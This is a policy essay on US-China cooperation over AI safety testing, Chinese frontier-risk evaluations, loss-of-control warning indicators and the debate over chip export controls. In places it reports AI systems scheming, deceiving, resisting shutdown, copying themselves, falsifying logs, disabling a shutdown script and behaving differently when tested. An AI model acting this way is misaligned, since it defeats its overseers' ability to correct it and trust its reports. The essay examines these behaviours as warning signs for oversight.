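Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggested as a rule of thumb that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely. He proposed that the two sides discuss their broad approaches to testing if detailed exchanges prove too risky.

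Some techniques do seem safe to share, however. Tse and colleagues describe studies in which developers removed hazardous material from a model's training data. The resulting models were far more resistant to harmful retraining than models patched afterwards, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. American experts could explain this method to Chinese colleagues, but they should not share the list of what to remove, because an attacker could use it to find hazardous material.

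Supporters of an exchange have a Cold War precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) and Knight and Singer's essay recall that Americans shared information with the Soviet Union about preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That was an easier case, because a lock that prevents unauthorised use doesn't make a warhead more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Singer, concluded that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the specific area.

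### Sorting five kinds of information

Singer wrote in his May article that neither side should explain how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge from fields such as biology that could increase the risks. The April essay also ruled out sharing specific red-teaming tactics or any safeguard that depends on access to a model's inner workings. The two sides could still discuss tools that work from outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions.

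Suppose American researchers have tested whether a model helps novices do virus-related laboratory work. Singer's limits would sort their information roughly as follows.

| Information | Exchange it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definitions, such as what counts as serious help to a novice | Yes | Both sides need to know what they are talking about, and a definition gives nobody a new ability |
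| Summary results, such as how much more often novices with AI succeeded | Yes for released models, rarely for others | The result warns others of a danger, but for an unreleased model it also shows a rival how advanced the developer is |
| Test structure, such as the size of the groups, laboratory security and harmless stand-in experiments | Yes | It helps the other side run a sound and safe study of its own |
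| The prompts that got the model to help | No | Anyone could use them to get the same help |
| Specialist biological data, such as which changes make a virus more dangerous | No | An attacker could use the data without any AI |

Whether to keep summary results secret is hard to decide. A strict reading of the essay's principle would require it, but CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab already publish such results, and the results can't serve as a warning to people who never see them. Revealing a test's structure is also riskier in hacking than in biology, because a complete hacking exercise with automatic scoring is what a developer needs to train a model.

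A second reason to keep prompts and test questions private is that a test loses its value once developers have trained their models on it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, but it was significantly weaker on a software-engineering test that CAISI had created itself and that had not leaked into training data.

Other writers would share more. MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed Knight and Singer's two topics (a common understanding of risks and best practices for reducing them) but said each side should feel free to share its "approaches and tools". Kyle Chan's guidelines included examples of prompts from attempted misuse. Sharing jailbreaks might be unsafe even after developers have blocked them, because they might still work on older open-weight models. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposed a joint committee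 of officials and outside experts to write evaluation guidelines. The proposal would also let scientists compare warning signs in particular models, especially closed ones. American companies would probably resist this, since they guard what they know about their closed models.

### How much testing China does

The best-known Chinese tests are by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published results for 18 Chinese and Western models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or for copying themselves. The lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and it wanted a more detailed study before saying more. Knight and Singer wrote that the lab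 had "identified biological and chemical risks in most models", which is stronger than the lab's own conclusion.

Singer cited Jack Clark's remark that the lab's results resembled Anthropic's, but didn't say which results Clark had compared. The 18 models the lab studied included two versions of Claude, so the two organisations had studied some of the same models, and agreement between their results is some evidence that their methods are compatible. The lab also used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so some of the exchange that Singer wanted was already happening in public.

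Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update from February, has more complex hacking scenarios and tests ways to reduce the risks. But it covers only five areas and leaves out biology and chemistry, although American advocates of talks worry most about biological weapons.

Other Chinese organisations test for extreme risks too. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led work on a second set of tests, also published in February, in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). That month the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its own tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT had earlier found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking (*AI Safety in China #24*). Companies could register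 to have their models tested in June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT gives them certificates and publicises results, but it left most models anonymous in its 2025 results, so outsiders could not tell which had done badly.

Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers. According to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score in biology rose by 38 per cent in a year and the highest in hacking by 31 per cent. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Claude stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk scores had since risen severalfold.

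Institutes do nearly all of this work. Sheehan was referring to companies when he said that regulation leaves Chinese developers little time for such tests. He saw "a funny inverse" in the United States, where companies had few government requirements to meet and put their energy into voluntary testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, is consistent with his account. It lists twelve companies with policies that link test results to safeguards, and none is Chinese.

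Another possible factor, which Sheehan mentioned in July, is that technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China. An exchange of methods could help a great deal if inexperience is the main problem. But if the problem is the regulatory burden, Chinese companies could learn the methods and still not use them until Beijing required it.

There are signs that Beijing might. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Lab, leads a new group working on national technical standards for AI safety, and such standards could make extreme-risk tests part of the compliance work that companies already do. ByteDance had a new safety department by October. Z.ai's November framework with Concordia is more detailed than anything Sheehan described in May, but its recommendations aren't binding on Z.ai.

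### Who would take part

CAISI is the obvious American participant because it already tests Chinese models. But it depends on American developers, who know most about their own models. Singer wanted the government to work closely with these companies so that officials would not accidentally give away trade secrets or national security information. He added that officials should remember that the companies have their own interests. A company might call a harmless method secret to keep it from a competitor, or tell CAISI less if it thought the information would end up in Beijing.

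China has no close equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country abroad and advises the government, but in June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described it as a coalition of existing institutions that did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its members do include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and Knight and Singer suggested inviting experts from these institutions, who understand the technology and are close to the government. Asia Society warns that an endorsement by the two leaders will produce only a channel for talks unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps.

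China's absence from the international network of AI safety institutes makes it harder to exchange testing methods. The network's members share research and ways of testing models, and the United States and Britain have tested models together. Chinese testers can read what these institutes publish, but they miss the discussions of what went wrong. Knight and Singer proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute talk to each side separately, which could maintain some contact when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

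Scientists also met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, just after the Beijing summit, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on that meeting. The steering committee included Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum.

### Whether a bad result stops a release

Better Chinese tests will protect Americans only if developers or officials act on the results. With open-weight models, they have to act before release, but American testing usually comes too late for that. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI did not finish assessing it until 8 July.

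GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of a Chinese company changing a release because of such concerns. On 14 August Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights and wrote on the download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

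The two-week delay gave defenders a short head start, but anyone could get the model afterward. Z.ai also cannot rely on any safeguards it added during the delay, because, as Axios reports, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, nevertheless present the release as a good example of staged access.

The Chinese government could give test results more weight. In July it discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options included barring their public release, according to The Wire China (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China. Under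 such a system, a test result could determine whether a model is made public. But Beijing might withhold a model as a national asset and let its own hackers use it. Withholding it would then protect Americans from criminals but not from the Chinese state.

Knight and Singer find some encouragement in China's response to gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. China punished him and later brought its rules close to those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. This shows that Beijing will restrict its own researchers when it sees a reason to. However, it acted after a public scandal, and it was not racing the United States to produce gene-edited babies.

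Sheehan also sees a benefit that doesn't depend on any particular release. If each government knows nothing about the other's testing, it will assume the other is taking no precautions, which makes racing more tempting. When a Chinese official says that his government takes a risk "very seriously", American officials can ask how the tests work instead of taking his word for it. The answers will often show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. The Center for American Progress proposed a working group in September in which each side would explain how it uses testing. American members could start by asking what result would have made Z.ai withhold GLM-5.3, and who would have made that decision.

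## Chinese experts' proposals and the dispute over loss of control

In the days around the Beijing summit, several Chinese scholars also proposed that the two countries compare how they test models, though on conditions that American writers had seldom discussed. None of them spoke for the government, as AI Safety in China points out, but they help shape the debate inside China. Their articles are therefore better evidence of what Beijing might accept than of what it had decided.

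### What the analysts proposed

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the most modest proposals. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she doubted that a sweeping agreement was realistic and suggested four smaller steps: exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises in which officials practice responding to an AI accident, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. She worried mainly that one government would mistake the other's technical failure for an attack, and that AI systems would act too fast for anyone to check. The exercises may be the easiest step to arrange, because officials can use an invented accident without revealing anything about a real model, and Xiao would let each country run the same scenario separately.

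By September, Xiao had a longer list of subjects, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorted into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society. She thought misuse was the most promising subject to start with, and proposed voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled hacking that both governments would treat as unacceptable. For malfunctions, she proposed a joint technical group that would meet regularly. The effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, might be the least politically sensitive subject, but discussing them would also make it easy for the two governments to avoid the harder ones.

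Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests widening the 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, he proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and taking it to the United Nations. He says the United States and China could also extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, once unofficial experts have worked out which ones.

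Sun has a more original plan for deepening the statement. Experts would break nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, then look for the risks of using AI at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two sides would need to agree on red lines within those systems. This would address the main gap in the 2024 wording, which allows AI in warning sensors and in advice to leaders, but it would also require officials to discuss some of their most secret equipment. Sun knows that openness about nuclear forces is unlikely soon, and he advises against rushing into substantive military talks, so retired officers and scholars would probably do this work for some years.

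Sun's civilian agenda ranges from loss of control and terrorism to unemployment, climate forecasting and the ethics of human identity. He hopes that a focus on risk would let the two countries see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The 2024 Geneva talks suffered because the delegations came to discuss different things, and an agenda this broad could easily cause the same problem.

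Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more concerned with the terms of cooperation. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) set out the principles of reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

Reciprocity means neither country writes the standards for the other. Cai thought China could support compatible formats for evaluations, shared terms and exchanges on testing methods. It could not treat one country's test results as an international standard, or let safety testing become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights and training data. Under this principle, Chinese experts could discuss with CAISI how it had tested GLM-5.2, but would reject a demand that Z.ai change the model because of the results. MacCarthy's later idea of barring uncertified foreign models from American platforms might be acceptable, but only if China had helped write the tests.

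Cai used "boundaries" to mean limiting the talks to dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and autonomous systems that escape control. He used "openness" to mean giving developing countries a part in making the rules and help with computing power, data and training. That could conflict with the American preference for a small, technical, two-country channel. Researchers at Fudan suggested a sensible way to avoid this in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). The two governments would handle crisis communication, military risks and misuse between themselves, and leave the sharing of AI's benefits to multilateral bodies.

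The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Shi's *How China and the US can coexist peacefully* describes as a state think tank, is closer to the leadership than the university centres. On 13 May it published a paper proposing "constructive strategic stability" as the aim of the US–China relationship, and Xi used the same phrase with Trump the next day. Most of CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) concerns the rivalry as a whole, which its researchers think has reached a "strategic stalemate". On AI, according to AI Safety in China, they cited Mythos as an example of how fast capabilities were advancing. They warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a way of governing it. Sun, by contrast, denied that he wanted a "G2",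 in which two powers decide for everyone.

### The complaints about Washington

In an interview published the day before Trump arrived, the ambassador, Xie Feng, called competition in AI "only natural" and asked for a "race to the top" in which both sides give development and security equal weight (CGTN, 2026). He also said the world did not want an AI "iron curtain", technological enclosure or a "Star Wars-style rivalry".

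People's Daily warned of an "AI Iron Curtain" on 1 June and, like Xie, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, according to Tian in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. The commentary (People's Daily, 2026) describes making AI safe and beneficial as the two countries' greatest common interest in the field. It also argues that the United States and China have complementary strengths and that broad cooperation would speed up technical progress. American supporters of talks wanted to discuss safety without helping China's AI industry, but the official Chinese offer combined the two.

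Xiao mainly objected to describing AI development as a race, for three reasons. She argued that the description hides how far AI in each country depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source code from elsewhere. It also rewards speed, which makes sharing information about risks politically difficult, and it leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. The second reason is the strongest, because developers under pressure to ship a model have less time to test it. The first is weaker than she suggests. The United States can restrict chips because Chinese companies depend on foreign suppliers, so dependence can be leverage in a race as well as a reason to end it. The idea of a race also has support in China, where Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, wanted the country to build its own Mythos.

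Xiao complained that Washington increasingly justified chip controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as matters of national security. Cai told the news site Guancha in August, in an interview republished by Fudan University, that the pressure had grown under three administrations. It began with the blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei, and by then the second Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Yet Xiao's request in September was quite small. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, which would not require Washington to lift any existing controls.

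The last complaint was that Americans use safety as an excuse. Cai wrote that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) more bluntly accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation.

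This has some merit, since a safety rule can also protect American companies from cheap competitors. But CAISI and others found differences in how readily models answered dangerous questions. One way to tell whether a rule is a safety measure or a trade barrier is to see whether Washington also applies it to American open-weight models with the same weaknesses.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Chinese state media and other commentators said that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times. American sceptics had long said that China wanted talks because it was behind.

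### Three Americans in Shanghai and Beijing

The two governments had disagreed most about loss of control. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical. In April 2026, three Americans went to China as private citizens to raise those worries again. Kelly and colleagues spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing.

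Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. Karson Elmgren, who later helped design an AI incident channel, explained how developers might supervise systems too complicated for people to check unaided. They could use several layers of monitoring, study what happens inside a model, and have other AI systems help with oversight. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had worked on cybersecurity at the White House, presented a way to spot warning signs early.

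They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they did not report what any Chinese participant had told them, so their account is weak evidence of Beijing's views. Xiao spoke at the same forum in Shanghai about how the idea of a race damages risk management (Xiao (2026), in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*). She wrote in May that the unofficial dialogues had covered loss of control and that many experts on both sides had similar concerns.

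Other contacts had continued. In March, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum had met scholars at Fudan to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* warns against mistaking such exchanges for cooperation between governments.

### How the warning signs are meant to work

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies Kelly's method, which comes from military intelligence, to AI systems. Military analysts who fear an invasion list what an enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards the border, and then watch for it. The paper counts control as lost when the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what a system does.

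They call a behaviour that might signal this danger an indicator, and a documented case of it an indication. There are seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing obedient;
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources or permissions without authorisation;
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation;
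- drifting away from safe behaviour over time, possibly because the system has modified itself.

The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several cases in real use that show a consistent pattern |
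| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that do not work, and harm on a large scale |

The scale is useful because it separates what people have observed from what they predict. An American who expects a catastrophe and a Chinese official who thinks the idea far-fetched could still agree that a particular agent had disabled its own shutdown script. Sullivan thought Chinese officials found extreme risks abstract, and a record of incidents is much more concrete.

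The scale would need more work before two governments could use it. For example, the 2026 intrusions by internal OpenAI and Anthropic models look like level 2 because there were only a few, but the one in which the agents falsified logs starts to resemble level 4. The scale does not specify whether an event needs all the features of level 4 or just one. Washington and Beijing could easily place the same event two levels apart, and each might suspect the other of doing so for political reasons.

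Nobody has seen a full loss of control, whereas intelligence analysts have studied many real invasions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts in its introduction that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. All seven behaviours had already appeared somewhere by February 2026, so seeing one is weak evidence of how close the danger is. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says policymakers don't even have a shared, usable understanding of the term. Some models also change their behaviour when they detect a test, so a period without these behaviours is not necessarily safe.

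Still, this kind of exchange would meet most of Cai's conditions. A report that an agent had opened cloud accounts without permission need not include weights or training data. But the other country would have to take the developer's word for signs that appear only inside a model, such as hidden reasoning.

### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese officials had spoken about the danger before Geneva. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that November. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants international limits on advanced AI, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)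 to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the collection is unlikely to include contrary remarks.

Documents meant for use inside China then began to address loss of control. In September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety governance framework. It listed as a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The national emergency plan of February 2025 is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, because the "AI security incidents" it covers could be ordinary hacks or failed systems.

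These texts were not settled policy. The frameworks are non-binding guidance. According to Matt Sheehan, the government had not yet formed a view on AI safety when the second one appeared. The specialists who draft standards were probably further along in their thinking than the officials who would have to act on them.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, after the summit, Xi himself said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". According to Xiao, safety was one of the speech's four main themes.

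Xi also used the older phrase "secure and controllable", which Kimmel had pointed out was ambiguous. An official who said that China had lost control of a model might mean that the public could use it to read banned material. A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times argued that Beijing's primary concern in governing AI was politics, narrative control and power, more than the technology itself. The passage about AI copying itself is hard to reconcile with that view, because it has nothing to do with censorship. The phrase "human control" is also closer to what the Americans meant in Geneva. But a government can worry about both kinds of control, and China's rules for companies still deal mostly with the political kind.

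### Sincere or tactical

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance attributes to the Council on Foreign Relations, among others, the sceptical view that China joins AI talks to delay the separation of the two countries' technology and gain time to catch up. On this view, Chinese officials use language they have learned appeals to Americans. Xi's speech did have diplomatic uses, since China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that July and a leader who warns of runaway AI looks like a responsible host. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* before the May summit thought Beijing was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails.

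The domestic documents are the best evidence against the suspicion that Chinese warnings about loss of control are meant to win concessions from Washington. A standards committee writes for Chinese companies and regulators, and a passage about self-copying AI in its guidance would do little to sway American negotiators. In January 2025, with the Trump administration about to turn away from AI safety, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. China had little to gain from appealing to American fears at that moment, though Ding may have been speaking to Europe and the developing world.

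Chinese specialists' concern about loss of control is probably sincere, and it has reached the top leadership. It is less clear how much China would give up to address it, since almost all the evidence so far consists of statements. Fear of runaway AI and a desire to catch up can also coexist, and both would give China a reason to want the United States to slow down.

The most convincing evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously would be a rule that required Chinese developers to test for it and let regulators delay any model that failed, even a closed one. The limits on overseas access that Beijing discussed with Alibaba and others in July are ambiguous evidence, because they would protect a national asset as well as the public. Delaying a closed model at home would slow China in the AI race without the benefit of protecting a national asset.

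It would strengthen the sceptics' case if Chinese negotiators asked for a pause on only the most capable models, which are mostly American. An offer to accept limits that restrict China about as much as the United States would be hard to explain as a tactic. So would a prompt warning about an accident at a Chinese laboratory that Washington had not yet noticed. Even publishing an agenda would help a little.

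Many Americans would also test whether China keeps attending the talks after Washington tightens export controls. If China's aim is to get better chips, its interest should fade once it is clear that none are coming. But a walkout would be weak evidence of bad faith. China suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, and few people concluded that its government did not care about climate change.

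## The case for pressure on China alongside talks

Chris McGuire thought Washington should talk to China and tighten export controls at the same time. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit, he argued that a dialogue could build relationships, but that only a much larger American lead in AI would change Chinese policy. McGuire worked on AI under Biden after serving as the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, and he draws heavily on the Cold War.

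### McGuire's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The Chinese government fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, so it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.
2. It distrusts arms control and would see any limit on its AI as arms control. Chinese military strategists call such negotiations a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.
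3. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe.
4. While China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, it will not make and keep a serious agreement.
5. If China were far behind and saw American AI as a grave threat, it would accept limits in return for even modest limits on the United States.

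McGuire sees three ways to proceed. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls. Or it could leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind. He considers only the second option responsible, and he would accept a dialogue alongside it if it dealt only with safety.

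He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and thought tighter controls could stretch the US lead to 18 or 24 months. He was confident because he expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. But Chinese companies could still buy some American chips, smuggle others through third countries, rent them from cloud companies, or make their own with American equipment.

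The 2 per cent figure covers production, and Chinese developers can use much more computing power than China produces. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that also argues for tighter controls, cites an estimate that such controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That is a large advantage, but much smaller than the fifty to one that McGuire's figure might suggest.

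McGuire is less convincing about verification. He writes that nobody could verify an agreement made under present conditions, but that a much weaker China would comply because it would fear detection. He says superior American models would make detection possible, but he doesn't explain how they would find a secret training run.

The fifth premise also requires Washington to restrain its own models when its lead is largest. Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers opposed talks because they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race". A two-year lead would probably strengthen that view.

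### How well the premises hold up

The Geneva talks support the first premise, since the Chinese side quickly turned the discussion to export controls. The Los Angeles Times describes an older pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets, as when China joined the World Trade Organization.

Other evidence gives less support to the idea that Beijing saw the talks as a way to get chips. McGuire writes that China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but his former colleague Julian Gewirtz remembered that Beijing at first had no interest. If it had seen the talks as a way to get chips, it should have been keener. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, cited by Brookings, said chip controls were not a major topic at the May summit.

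China distrusts arms control but has accepted some agreements. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. These agreements bind many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons. This record suggests that Beijing can accept rules that don't single it out or keep it permanently in second place.

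The third premise relies on an overstated historical claim. McGuire writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had "zero substantive results" before the missile crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within nine months. But in December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions there and lets the signatories inspect one another's stations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, and the Soviet Union did not resume testing until September 1961.

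McGuire could reply that neither example is significant, since the superpowers had no weapons in Antarctica to give up and the moratorium was an informal pause that collapsed. A weaker version of his broader point holds, because the first lasting limits on the superpowers' own nuclear testing did come after the crisis. But the earlier cases show that rivals can accept modest limits without a scare. In the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, as in the Antarctic Treaty, both sides ruled out something neither was planning to do.

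Chinese leaders do have some similar experience. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and the Chinese leadership left Beijing for fear of a strike. The crisis helped push China towards the United States but didn't lead to arms control, so a frightening experience may change a government's alliances more than its view of weapons.

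The last two premises are the most important and the most doubtful. As Kimmel noted, China seems unwilling to negotiate nuclear limits while it is behind, and it has been far behind the United States for more than sixty years. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow accepted the 1963 test ban when it had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington, as McGuire's theory predicts, but it agreed to limit the missiles themselves only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. Unlike McGuire, the China Books Review essay *Before parity* concluded from the nuclear precedent that a credible conversation about controlling AI would have to wait until China had comparable capabilities.

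### Whether pressure makes a rival careful or hurried

McGuire expects a country that is clearly losing to become more cautious. After Mythos, there were hints that some Chinese developers felt they were losing. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leading Chinese developers had said they might never catch up. But Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 responded to Mythos by calling for a Chinese version.

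Nuclear history has examples of both reactions. Mao Zedong started China's weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation over Taiwan and after American nuclear threats in the Korean War. After backing down over Cuba, Soviet leaders were more willing to accept one limit, and they signed the test ban. They were also more determined never to be so weak again, so they built missiles as fast as they could.

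*Before parity* warned that the further behind China believes it is, the greater its incentive to hold the leader back through sabotage. It also suggested that Beijing might nationalise its AI laboratories, which would concentrate talent but destroy the relatively free market that had helped them progress.

Anthropic argues that a close race is the greater danger. It says that if Chinese developers are level or just behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants a US lead of 12 to 24 months and thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the lead is large. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would weaken.

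The argument works better for the leader than for the follower. A laboratory with a two-year lead can spend several months on testing, but its rival still wants to catch up and has less computing power to spare for tests. American companies also race one another. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which did about as well in the British institute's simulated attack on a company, so a longer lead over China would not have given Anthropic much more time.

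ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025, when he expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. If the contest lasts decades, a temporary lead is worth less and the resentment it causes matters more.

Tighter controls would probably slow Chinese AI development but also make it more rushed. McGuire still has a good reason to want them. The best open-weight models come from China, so slowing Chinese developers would delay the day when anyone can download a very dangerous model. That benefit doesn't depend on Beijing changing its mind or signing an agreement.

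### Mallaby's case against the chip controls

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in January 2023. By spring 2026 he thought they had failed and that the United States should seek an agreement with China on AI safety. He changed his mind partly because of an eight-day book tour of China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and people brought up safety before he did. He admitted to The Wire China that this was not an exhaustive survey. His translator warned him that few people in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate.

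The two men debated the policy in Mallaby's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby made three objections. First, China can get around the controls through smuggling and cloud services. McGuire conceded that the Chinese company DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud computers. Second, a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country adopts AI in its companies and armed forces. Third, Washington gave up the chance to recruit China against terrorists and rogue states by treating it as the enemy.

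McGuire replied that the controls would have more effect as models needed more chips. He estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would make about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans implied that the gap would grow to 17 times in two years. He said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

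On the third objection, he said the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it much riskier than a large American lead. The administration expected Beijing to take the technology without cooperating in good faith.

Mallaby's alternative goes far beyond exchanging information. Governments in both countries would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. Other countries would have to follow, he argued, because only the United States and China could build a complete AI industry. In return, those countries would receive AI services, as countries without nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He answered the objection that China could not be trusted by pointing out that Washington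 had made deals with Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba.

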